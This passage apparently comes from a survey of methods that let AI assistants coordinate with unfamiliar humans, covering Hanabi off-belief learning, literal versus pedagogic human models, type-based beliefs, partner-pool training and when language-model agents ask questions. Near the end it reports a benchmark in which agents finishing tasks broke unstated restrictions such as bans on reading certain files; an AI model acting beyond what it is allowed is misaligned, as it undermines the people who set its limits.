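The proof requires players to take turns. When two players act at once, the designer can put their actions in order and hide the first from the second player, but the second player then treats the first player's choice as random. Muglich and colleagues describe a game where this workaround fails. Two players each pull one of three levers, see what the other chose, and then pull again, earning a point for each match. A good rule for strangers is to begin at random, repeat the lever if they match, and otherwise switch to the lever neither pulled. Other-Play finds this rule, which averages 4/3 matches. For an off-belief agent, every lever has the same expected value in both rounds, so it averages 2/3. With only two levers, Other-Play fails too, because after a match it is equally good for both players to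 repeat or for both to switch.

### What higher levels add

Grounded play is level 1 of off-belief learning. A level 2 player uses level 1 as its base policy, so it interprets past actions as the choices of a sensible player who read everything literally. If its partner passes up a move that looks useful, the level 2 player infers that the partner probably saw a reason not to make it. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base, and so on.

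Hu and colleagues tested four levels and Other-Play in two-player Hanabi with three partners. One was the human clone, which had learned from games on a board game website. The other two were learning agents that signalled mainly with rank hints or mainly with colour hints.

| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With the human clone | With the rank-hint partner | With the colour-hint partner |
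|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level 1 shows that a team can score nearly 21 points in Hanabi without conventions. The agent knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 percent of the cards it played. It also scored almost the same with agents from other runs as with itself, as the uniqueness proof predicts. With the human clone, it beat Other-Play by five points. (Other-Play's high score with the rank-hint partner means little, because that partner came from the same set of Other-Play runs.)

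Level 2 gained another 2.5 points with the clone, but the next two levels together added only 0.7. The score with the colour-hint partner kept rising, while the score with the rank-hint partner fell after level 2. The higher levels apparently rely on the convention that Fukushima and Puphal found at level 5, in which a colour hint means "play this card". This convention is less arbitrary than a self-play code because it follows from a calculation that others can repeat, but a person who uses rank hints to mean that has still not agreed to it.

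### Is it safer to assume that the human is teaching?

Hanabi's rules guarantee part of what a hint reveals, but nothing similar guarantees what a person's behaviour reveals about their goals. An assistant that infers goals therefore needs some assumption about how people pursue them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two such assumptions. A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that show an observer what the goal is. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

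In their example, a robot watches someone walk in order to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal human uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, but a pedagogic human always uses the grass to make the point. Suppose the robot initially gives both possibilities equal probability, and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot's probability that the grass is allowed becomes

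0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The pedagogic robot's probability becomes 0. If the person was simply walking somewhere, the robot has ruled out something that may well be true. A literal robot watching a teacher makes the milder mistake of staying unsure when it could have been certain.

Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking. Let R₀ and H₀ be the literal robot and human, and R₁ and H₁ the pedagogic ones. In any game where both partners receive the same reward,

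J(R₁, H₁) ≥ J(R₀, H₁) ≥ J(R₀, H₀) ≥ J(R₁, H₀).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because the pedagogic human adjusts her behaviour to suit the literal robot, and the proof assumes this does not make things worse. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

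Which robot to build depends on the ranking, but also on how many people teach and how much reward each mistake loses. Suppose the four rewards, in the order above, are 10, 6, 5 and 4. Choosing the pedagogic robot gains 4 points with a teacher and loses 1 point with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than one person in five teaches. If the rewards are 10, 9, 8 and 0, it is better only if more than eight in nine people teach.

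To see what happens with real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which made eight possible sets of rules. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would receive that learner's points as a bonus. The robots had to work out the rules from the routes.

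The pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching, as the ranking predicts. But it was also slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, where any advantage should have appeared. Its model of teaching came from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same recordings.

This is partly because people taught in different ways, or not at all. The literal model fitted 30 percent of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

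A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes far better, but it did not make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. In their example with nine observations, one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does. But when each model is used to infer the hidden goals from those actions, the first gives the true goals a combined probability of 0.125 and the second about 0.148. A developer who selects a behavioural clone by its prediction score could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring people's goals.

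### The human's part in an assistance game

Some methods assume teaching in their definition of an ideal solution. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the framework behind the assistance games described in the previous section. The best solution to such a game is the pair of policies, one for the robot and one for the human, that the two would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learned the goal.

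In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human who ignores the robot makes two of them. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Under the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

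Someone who has never heard of this arrangement will probably just make two staples. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) emphasises her incentive to be informative, but she can't act on it without knowing how the robot will interpret her. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger assistance games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In these games the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and the result is better for her. If the person is not teaching, that robot risks the error Milli and Dragan describe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both partners to follow a coordinated policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that the solution could help train people to teach robots better.

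The random base policy from off-belief learning would not solve this problem. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how well the robot expected the human to pursue her goal. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing about the goal, because every action was equally likely whatever she wanted. One that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between goals with the same best route. The robot did best when it expected her to pursue her goal well but imperfectly. An assistant can learn the colour of a card from a hint without considering why the hint was given, but to learn what someone wants, it must assume that their actions depend at least partly on what they want.

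### The price of caution

A grounded assistant ignores information that people convey. In the human Hanabi games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, literal information guaranteed success for only 42 percent of the cards people played. In about two thirds of all plays, exactly one hint had identified the card. Based on literal information, 41.1 percent of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.5 percent did. A grounded partner would have to wait for a second hint, which uses another token, or take what looks like a serious risk.

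Reading actions literally can also make an assistant too optimistic. When people with AI partners played cards that no hint had identified, 84.3 percent of those cards failed, more than the 72.2 percent a literal reading predicted. In the human games, the literal reading was too pessimistic, predicting that 68.5 percent of such cards would fail when 22.3 percent did.

The same problem affects level-1 agents playing with copies of themselves. Fukushima and Puphal found that when these agents played a newly drawn card that no hint had identified, the play failed 13.9 percentage points more often than predicted. One likely reason is that partners tend to hint at useful cards, so a card they leave unmentioned is worse than average. An agent that treats its partner's silence as meaningless is also making an assumption about the partner.

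Higher levels recover some of the lost information, but not the indirect hints that people use. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a method whose beliefs rest on a fixed base policy may not be able to express these hints.

### What grounded play still expects from the human

In the pet game, Alice pays 5 points because she expects Bob to look at the animal and name it correctly. If he does so with probability q, removing the barrier is worth

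−5 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 15.

This beats ending the game for 1 point only if q is above 0.8. The off-belief agent assumes that Bob will follow the policy it is learning and so will almost always guess correctly. It does not estimate q from the human's behaviour. This resembles the planner in the first section that expected the user to follow all its advice, although expecting Bob to name a visible animal is much more modest.

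Naming the animal you see is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because no alternative is equally good. Anyone who understands the game and wants a high score will do it. But a real Bob may be distracted, misunderstand the rules or have lost interest, and he never promised to cooperate sensibly.

Grounded play also requires the human to read the assistant's actions literally, because the assistant assumes its future partner will. People often read more into them, as they did with the hand-written Hanabi program Outer. Its hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than those of the two programs that reason about people's interpretations. But only 43.5 percent of the cards Outer's hints identified were playable, compared with 57 to 59 percent for the others. When people responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 30.8 percent of the time with Outer and about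 8 percent with the others. A grounded assistant runs the same risk when it gives a colour hint only to describe a card and the human takes the hint as a recommendation to play.

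## How can the assistant stay uncertain about which convention the human uses?

An assistant can consider several policies that the human might be following, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as the human acts. It then doesn't have to decide in advance whether to trust a convention, which would mean either misreading people who don't follow it or losing information from people who do.

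Game theorists have used this idea since the 1960s. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call it the type-based method. A type is a complete candidate policy: a program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action the human could take next. Designers can write types by hand, generate them from the rules of the task, or learn them from recordings. If H is the history so far, the probability of type θ is

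P(θ | H) = P(θ) · L(H | θ) / Σθ′ P(θ′) · L(H | θ′)

P(θ) is the type's probability before the interaction starts. L(H | θ) multiplies together the probabilities that θ gave to each action the human has actually taken. The assistant then values each of its own actions, a, by averaging over the types and over what each type might do:

V(a) = Σθ P(θ | H) · Σb θ(b | H) · Q(a, b)

Here b is the human's action, and Q(a, b) is the total reward the assistant expects if it takes action a now, the human takes action b, and the assistant keeps planning in the same way. The full calculation grows exponentially with the size of the task, so practical planners look only a few steps ahead or sample possible futures.

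In Albrecht and colleagues' version, the assistant also updates its belief inside each simulated future, so the plan accounts for what a move would reveal about the human. The original version, in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, used the current belief throughout the simulation.

### Two candidates and one card

Take the card that is playable with probability 0.3, and suppose the assistant considers two types equally likely. One gives a colour hint for every playable card and for no other, and the other gives a hint half the time regardless. The assistant is unsure about both the human and the card, so it needs a joint belief about the two. The human now gives a colour hint for the card:

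| Human | Card | Before the hint | Chance of a hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the convention | Playable | 0.15 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Follows the convention | Not playable | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Hints half the time | Playable | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Hints half the time | Not playable | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

A hint lowers the probability that the human follows the convention from 0.5 to 0.375, because a human who follows it hints at only 30 percent of cards and the other type hints at 50 percent. The card is playable with probability 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625, the same as with the model of the whole population in the section on learned policies. With the same payoffs (+1 for a success and −1 for a failure), the assistant plays the card.

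Unlike the population model, the type-based belief changes once the assistant sees whether the play succeeds. If it succeeds, the convention's probability rises to 0.375/0.5625, or two thirds. If it fails, the probability drops to zero, because a human who follows the convention would never have hinted at that card. Each further success doubles the odds, so after five successes and no failures they are 32 to 1 in favour of the convention. After a failure, the assistant treats hints as uninformative and no longer plays a card because the human hinted at it.

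Suppose the human gives ten such hints. If the human follows the convention, the assistant that sticks to the population model and the type-based assistant both gain 10 points. If the human doesn't follow it, the first assistant plays all ten cards and loses 4 points on average, while the type-based assistant stops at its first failure and loses about 0.6.

Ruling out the convention after one failure is harsh, because people make mistakes. If the first type breaks the convention 1 percent of the time, one failure lowers the probability of that type to about 2 percent. It then takes six successes to bring the odds back to even. Since the assistant has stopped playing hinted cards, it has to observe those successes some other way, such as by discarding the cards.

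The starting probabilities matter too. With these payoffs, the assistant plays the first hinted card only if it gave the convention a probability above 0.4 beforehand. If it starts at 0.39 and looks only one step ahead, it doesn't play the card and learns slowly, from how often the human gives hints. In experiments with simple games, Albrecht and colleagues found that starting probabilities can significantly affect long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the assistant plans.

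### What the method guarantees

If the human sticks to one type, and that type is on the list with a starting probability above zero, the assistant's predictions eventually become correct. Albrecht and colleagues get this result by extending a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer.

The assistant can predict the human's actions correctly without knowing the human's type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the human cooperates for as long as the assistant does. After a defection, one type stops cooperating for good with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the human stops after the first defection, the odds move to 5 to 1 in favour of the second type and stay there, because both types now behave identically. The assistant then predicts every later action correctly but never learns the human's type. Similarly, two Hanabi players might behave alike until somebody tries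 a finesse, so an assistant too cautious to try one might never tell them apart.

The guarantee also fails if the human changes type. Suppose one type always chooses A, another always chooses B, and the human switches between them at random. After the human has chosen both actions, both types have probability zero and the formula gives 0/0. This is the same null-support failure as before, with policies in place of hidden cards.

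To keep a single surprising action from eliminating a type, the assistant can add the probabilities that the type gave to the human's actions instead of multiplying them. But the assistant then learns too little from consistent evidence. If a human follows the hint convention perfectly, one type gives each of their actions probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0.5. The two sums stay in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the convention's probability never rises above two thirds, however long the partners play.

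Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also gave recent actions more weight. When a simulated partner changed type every 10 to 20 steps, their planner did as well as one that always knew the current type. They then tested the method at a public science exhibition, where 427 visitors played 20 rounds of either Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors against computer opponents. They expected people to switch between a few simple behaviours, so they gave the planner a short list of those. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned about as much as the alternative algorithms, but the combined payoff of human and machine was significantly higher. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it won significantly more often. Neither game has conventions like Hanabi's, but a short hand-written list was evidently useful with strangers.

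### When the human's policy is not on the list

The probabilities in a type-based belief are relative. A type with a probability of 1 has only done better than the other candidates, and it may still describe the human badly.

Suppose the human uses a colour hint to mean "don't play this", and so hints at every unplayable card and at no playable one. After the first failed play, the assistant is certain that the human hints half the time, whether or not the card is playable. It thinks a hinted card has a 30 percent chance of being playable, when the true chance is zero, and it underestimates the chance for cards without hints. More evidence does not help, because only one candidate is left. Under that candidate, every hint has a probability of 0.5, so nothing the human does is unlikely.

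In an essay about inferring people's goals from their actions, Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong model can lead to more confident conclusions as evidence accumulates. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. One model assumes that people plan well apart from random errors. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model treats the whole sequence as random error and returns roughly to its starting estimate. A second model also allows for people who overvalue the present. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring, because it includes procrastination as a possible explanation.

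Adding candidates helps only if somebody thinks of the right ones. Another option is to test whether each candidate fits at all. If hints were unrelated to playability, ten hinted cards in a row would all be unplayable only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). Albrecht and colleagues automate such tests. Their program combines several statistical features of the human's behaviour into a single score and learns during the interaction how that score should vary if the candidate is right. They report high accuracy with little computation. The choice of features matters, because a test that measured only how often the human gives hints would miss a reversed convention.

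A test can reject every candidate without providing a replacement. The assistant could then fall back on grounded information or learn a new type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy added types that expect people to repeat what they did in similar situations. These worked well with one definition of similarity and less well with three others.

A list of wrong types can still be useful, because errors in a candidate type matter only if they lead the assistant to choose a worse action. In another of their simulations, three players collected food on a grid, and some items needed two or more players to lift them. The planner assumed that its partners followed simple rules and could see the whole grid, but they saw only part of it, and some were learning algorithms. With the version that favoured recent actions, the planner still earned more than three times as much per step as the alternative algorithms.

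### Losing confidence in the model

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac et al., 2018) uses a single model of the human, but the robot adjusts its confidence in that model. The model gives each human action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. When β is high, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is zero, they act at random. The robot keeps a belief about β and updates it after every action.

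Suppose a person seems to be walking towards a door. A step towards it has a value of 0, a step sideways −1 and a step away −2. With a β of 3, the model gives the step towards the door a probability of 0.95 and the step away 0.002. With a β of 0.2, those probabilities are 0.40 and 0.27. If the robot starts 90 percent sure of the higher β, it predicts another step towards the door with a probability of about 0.90. If the person then takes a single step away, the robot's confidence in the higher β falls to 7 percent, and the probability it gives to a step towards the door falls to 0.44. The robot then plans for a much wider range of movements. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a walking person.

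The same idea would help the planner with a fixed slip rate from the second section. If the planner were uncertain about the rate, repeated failures would raise its estimate until it treated the hints as carrying little information. But it would still not learn what the human was doing instead. A quadcopter can respond to a vague prediction by keeping its distance, but a Hanabi partner with a vague prediction loses the information in the hints.

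### Learning someone's consistent habits

A model that treats people's errors as random and independent misses their consistent habits. The clone without a memory in the ring-shaped kitchen has the same flaw, because after someone has gone clockwise eight times, it still gives each direction a probability of one half.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give probabilities to whole policies instead:

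P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

The assistant can start by treating policies with higher average total reward, J(π), as more likely. Because a policy connects a person's choices each time the same situation occurs, a few observations can reveal a habit. In a simplified case, the person goes clockwise with a fixed but unknown probability, and the assistant initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the first eight trips are all clockwise, the assistant predicts that the ninth will be too with probability (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9.

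There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained neural networks to generate plausible ones and to predict a person's next actions from their earlier ones. In Overcooked, the method predicted people's behaviour and supported collaboration about as well as behavioural cloning did, with far less human data. It partly solves the problem of the missing candidate, because nobody has to think of each habit in advance. However, it initially treats habits that greatly reduce reward as very unlikely, so it needs more evidence to recognize them.

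### When people have good reasons to reject advice, or bad ones

An assistant that gives advice may not know either the person's goal or the biases that affect their choices. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, let it keep beliefs about both. In their model, a person first picks an action and then considers the assistant's suggestion. The probability that they switch is

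exp(β · Δ) / (1 + exp(β · Δ)),

where Δ is how much better the suggestion seems to the person. Suppose β is 1 and the suggestion is really better by 2 points, but someone who misunderstands the problem thinks it is worse by 1. That person accepts it 27 percent of the time, while someone who understands the problem accepts it 88 percent of the time. If the assistant considers the two kinds of people equally likely, a rejection raises the probability of the misunderstanding to 86 percent. The assistant can then suggest something this person is more likely to accept.

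The person may also have rejected the suggestion because they want something else. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work showing that an observer cannot always identify both a person's goals and their biases from behaviour alone. Their method therefore depends on the range of goals and biases that the designer includes.

The planner draws a goal and a set of biases from its current beliefs, simulates an interaction with a person who has them, and repeats this many times. It favours advice with a good expected result, but also advice that different kinds of people would respond to differently, because the response will improve later advice. De Peuter and Kaski tested it with simulated people who were planning a day trip or managing a shop's stock. The planner did better than assistants that first learned the person's goal and then took over, and accounting for biases improved the results.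 Because the people were simulated, the tests do not show whether the modelled biases match those of real users.

### A belief learned from many partners

Hanabi players can have too many conventions to list in practice. Muglich and colleagues instead trained one network, which they call a generalized belief, on games played by several different policies. Like the belief in *Learned Belief Search*, it predicts the hidden cards from the history of a game. But because the training games follow different conventions, the network has to use the earlier moves to infer what a hint is likely to mean in the current game.

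The network predicted hidden cards under policies that were not in its training games nearly as well as a network trained on those policies. So it had learned something about how conventions vary, not just a set of particular conventions.

The second section described how they tested search with unfamiliar partners, using a belief learned from one policy. They also tested a generalized belief learned from all six training policies. They used it for search and, in one version of the agent, supplied the belief network's internal state as an extra input:

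| Test partners | Input from the generalized belief? | No search | Search, one-policy belief | Search, generalized belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | No | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | Yes | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| Other-Play | No | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| Other-Play | Yes | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |
| Other-Play, beliefs from Simplified Action Decoder | No | 17.49 | 18.47 | 18.54 |
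| Other-Play, beliefs from Simplified Action Decoder | Yes | 18.11 | 18.68 | 18.99 |

The belief input raised the score by about two points with Simplified Action Decoder partners (p < 0.001) and by 0.8 points with Other-Play partners, though the second gain is less certain (p ≈ 0.06). Search with the generalized belief helped the agent that lacked this input, but for the agent that had it, search added only about 0.1 points in the first two groups, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.45 and 0.40).

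One possible reason is that only part of the planning loop adapts to the partner. The belief network uses the partner's earlier moves to interpret the latest one, but the rollouts simulate partners chosen at random from the six training policies, regardless of those moves. A type-based planner would give more weight to the policies that fit the moves so far.

The agent's best score with Simplified Action Decoder partners was 12.47. This is double the 6.26 that those partners average with one another, but only about half of what they score with copies of themselves. Much of the improvement must come from training with six partners, since the agent scored 10.29 without the belief or search.

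### Training with varied partners

Many researchers leave out the belief and instead train the assistant with a large pool of partners. Fictitious Co-Play, a method Strouse and colleagues tested with 114 people, first trains several agents through self-play. It saves copies of each agent when it is untrained, half-trained and fully trained, so the pool includes both skilled and unskilled partners. It then freezes the pool and trains a new agent to maximise its average score with partners drawn at random.

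Whether such an agent represents uncertainty depends largely on whether it has a memory. An agent that sees only the current situation must respond the same way to every human in the pool. In the ten-hint example, it would play every hinted card, gaining 10 points with one kind of human and losing 4 with the other. An agent with a memory can score higher by stopping after a failed play, so training rewards it for behaving as if it had the belief in the first table. Nobody can read the probabilities from such an agent, and training may not find the best policy. But researchers can check whether it adapts by putting it in the same situation after two different histories and comparing its choices.

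### Partners that avoid certain places

A pool of partners is useful only if they differ in ways that matter. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues create variety by penalising partners for getting close to a chosen situation, such as standing at a particular spot in the kitchen, so that they have to finish the task another way. The program gradually stops blocking situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because the assistant learns little from a partner that can't finish the task. The assistant does not know what its partner is avoiding.

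In one test, four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must each go to a different one of four destinations, which they can do in 24 ways. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other training runs. With state blocking, the scores were 982 and 957. In an Overcooked kitchen with a central counter, agents paired with those from other runs scored 107 with Fictitious Co-Play and 168 with state blocking. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment and used the published settings for the others, which may account for some of the difference.

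Forty people then played short games in five kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery, and the players rated its teamwork the smoothest.

Most of this seems to come from tolerating variety among partners. In the kitchen with the central counter, removing the partners that avoid certain situations lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 38. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action, but removing that prediction lowered the score only to 142.

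### Partners with human reaction times

People also differ from programs in how quickly they react and how much they notice. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) simulates partners with these limits in a spacecraft-landing game. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. Each simulated partner has its own delay between seeing and acting, averaging about 140 to 190 milliseconds, and cannot detect small changes in speed or tilt.

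Simmons and colleagues compared these partners with 20 people who played alone. On a measure of overall difference in playing style, the limited partners differed from the people by 4.12 and the unlimited ones by 7.41. Two random halves of the human group differed from each other by about 1.19. The limits therefore made the partners more human-like, but they still differed from people much more than people differed from one another.

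The assistant trained with these partners averaged 251 points across four kinds of unfamiliar partner, compared with 252 for population-based training and 244 for Fictitious Co-Play. It scored 63 points higher with kinds of partner it had not trained with than with new partners of its own kind, while the other two methods' scores fell by 35 and 48 points. This contrast makes the new method look better than it is, because every assistant did worst with the slow partners. When tested with the same unfamiliar partners, the new method did no better than either of the others.

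The assistant has a memory, so it could learn how slow a particular partner is, but these scores do not show whether it does. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the assistant with 100 people, which will also show whether cross-play scores predict how well assistants work with humans.

### Partners and kitchens that both change

Zhang and colleagues, whose study with 73 people is described in the section on learned policies, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained a pool of self-play agents in thousands of generated kitchens. These agents still developed different habits. For example, when holding an onion below a pot, some tended to move left and others to go up to the pot. The researchers then trained the assistant with this pool, again in varied kitchens.

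The assistant also learns to predict the next state of the game from its own action and the history so far. Since the next state depends on what the partner does, good predictions require information about the partner. Zhang and colleagues could predict a partner's next movement from the assistant's internal state far better than by guessing, and could also infer the partner's skill. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores. Participants in the study with people rated this assistant as the most adaptive.

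This is evidence that the assistant learns about its current partner during a game. It is weaker evidence that the assistant represents uncertainty, because a network can store a best guess without storing how likely the guess is to be wrong.

### A partner who is out of sight

A clearer case is *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), in which Yang, Jeong and colleagues study cooking games where each player sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. Their assistant keeps explicit probabilities for where an unseen partner is and will be. It also predicts the partner's next few actions and, separately, how often the partner will take each action over the rest of the game. When choosing its own action, the assistant uses a measure of how spread out the location probabilities are, so it can act differently when it is unsure.

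With unfamiliar partners in an open kitchen, the assistant averaged 249 points, compared with 166 for the best alternative and 142 for Fictitious Co-Play. In a kitchen that kept the two players apart, its lead was too small to mean much. A better way of generating varied training partners raised the score from 163 to 182 without any explicit beliefs, and adding the beliefs raised it to 249. A larger network without beliefs did not help. Disconnecting the beliefs from a trained assistant lowered its scores, especially with partners who spent the most time out of sight, which shows that the assistant used its beliefs.

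Yang and colleagues then had 66 people play with their assistant and two others. People scored highest with Yang's assistant, ranked it first most often and rated it best in all six survey categories.

Despite the paper's title, the assistant predicts where a partner will go and what they will do, but does not infer what they mean by it. That is often enough in a kitchen, where a chopped onion is useful whatever the partner intended. In Hanabi, an assistant could predict exactly how often its partner gives colour hints and still not know whether a hinted card is playable. To work that out, it needs to know how the hints depend on the cards, which the candidates in the two-type example specify.

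## When should the assistant ask, test the human or show its own plan?

The assistants in the previous section mostly learn from whatever the human happens to do. An assistant can also reduce the uncertainty by asking a question, trying something and watching the response, or making its intentions easier to read so that the human can adjust.

### What a question is worth

Take the two-candidate example again, just after the human has given a colour hint for a card. The assistant gives the convention a probability of 0.375, and playing the card at once is worth 0.125 points on average. Now suppose the assistant can first ask which kind of human it has. (Hanabi forbids this, but most tasks do not.) If the human follows the convention, the assistant plays the card and gains 1 point. Otherwise, playing would lose 0.4 points on average, so it leaves the card alone. Learning the answer first is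 therefore worth

0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0 = 0.375,

and the question pays if it costs less than 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25 points.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents. For each possible question, the agent works out how well it could act after each answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts a fixed penalty per question and the value of acting now. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

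An answer that the assistant can reuse may be worth only a little more than one it can use once, because playing a card also tests the convention and risks little. In the ten-hint example from the previous section, the assistant stopped playing hinted cards after its first failure, so it lost only about 0.57 points when the hints were uninformative. Asking avoids that loss with probability 0.625, so it is worth about 0.36 points. But if a failure were so harmful that the assistant would never risk playing without an answer, asking would be worth 0.375 × 10, or 3.75 points.

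The human may also answer wrongly, perhaps because they have never thought about their hints as a system. If they answer correctly with probability r, the question is worth 0.625r − 0.375 points for a single card, which is 0.125 points when r is 0.8 and nothing when r is 0.6. Delay also makes asking less useful. If only one answer in three arrives in time, and the assistant otherwise misses its chance to play, asking is no better than playing at once.

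The calculation also uses the assistant's own belief, which may be wrong. A planner that is certain of the convention assigns zero value to every question about it, because no answer could change its belief. A planner that is certain but wrong may therefore never ask, even though it most needs to.

An assistant can sometimes give a provisional answer instead of asking a question, because the user can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes this possible correction in the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the agent's leading guess about what the user wants. If that guess has a probability of 0.6, the agent expects a correction 40 percent of the time. The chance of correction makes acting more attractive when a wrong answer is easy to reverse, as with a draft, but it doesn't help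 after the agent has deleted a file.

### Do language-model assistants ask when they should?

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and let AI agents question a simulated user who knew it. In 100 tasks that required various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 asked in 73 percent of attempts, and the share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 47 to 78 percent. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of attempts and improved from 42 to 74 percent. In 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and improved from 69 to 91 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

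Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, delays the work, and can erode trust if the agent does it too often. They then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. When told the user was waiting, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress score rose by 25.6 points. When told the user was busy, it asked 124 questions, and its score rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions raised the score by less than half as much per question as the first 124, so whether they were worth asking depends on how much the user minds being interrupted.

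These models date from late 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs. Each model ran in four harnesses (software that manages a model's context and tools). On tasks with unclear or missing information, agents asked questions in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in three harnesses and 26.6 percent in the fourth. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of answers using runs in which the agent had full information from the start. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing.

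When the missing information was a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, the estimated success rate rose only from 0 to 3.2 percent. The agents finished 77.5 percent of these tasks, but in every finished run they broke a restriction they hadn't been told about. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists, just as the planner has no reason to check a convention it is certain of.

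An answer can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points in their work. On the tool-using tasks, the share completed in at least one of three attempts was:

| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
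| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Which data or files to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Assistants that learned the goal after 30 percent of the work got only about a quarter of the benefit of learning it after 10 percent. Each figure comes from at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate test with a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 percent of sessions, but its first question came on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of sessions, and its first question came about halfway through.

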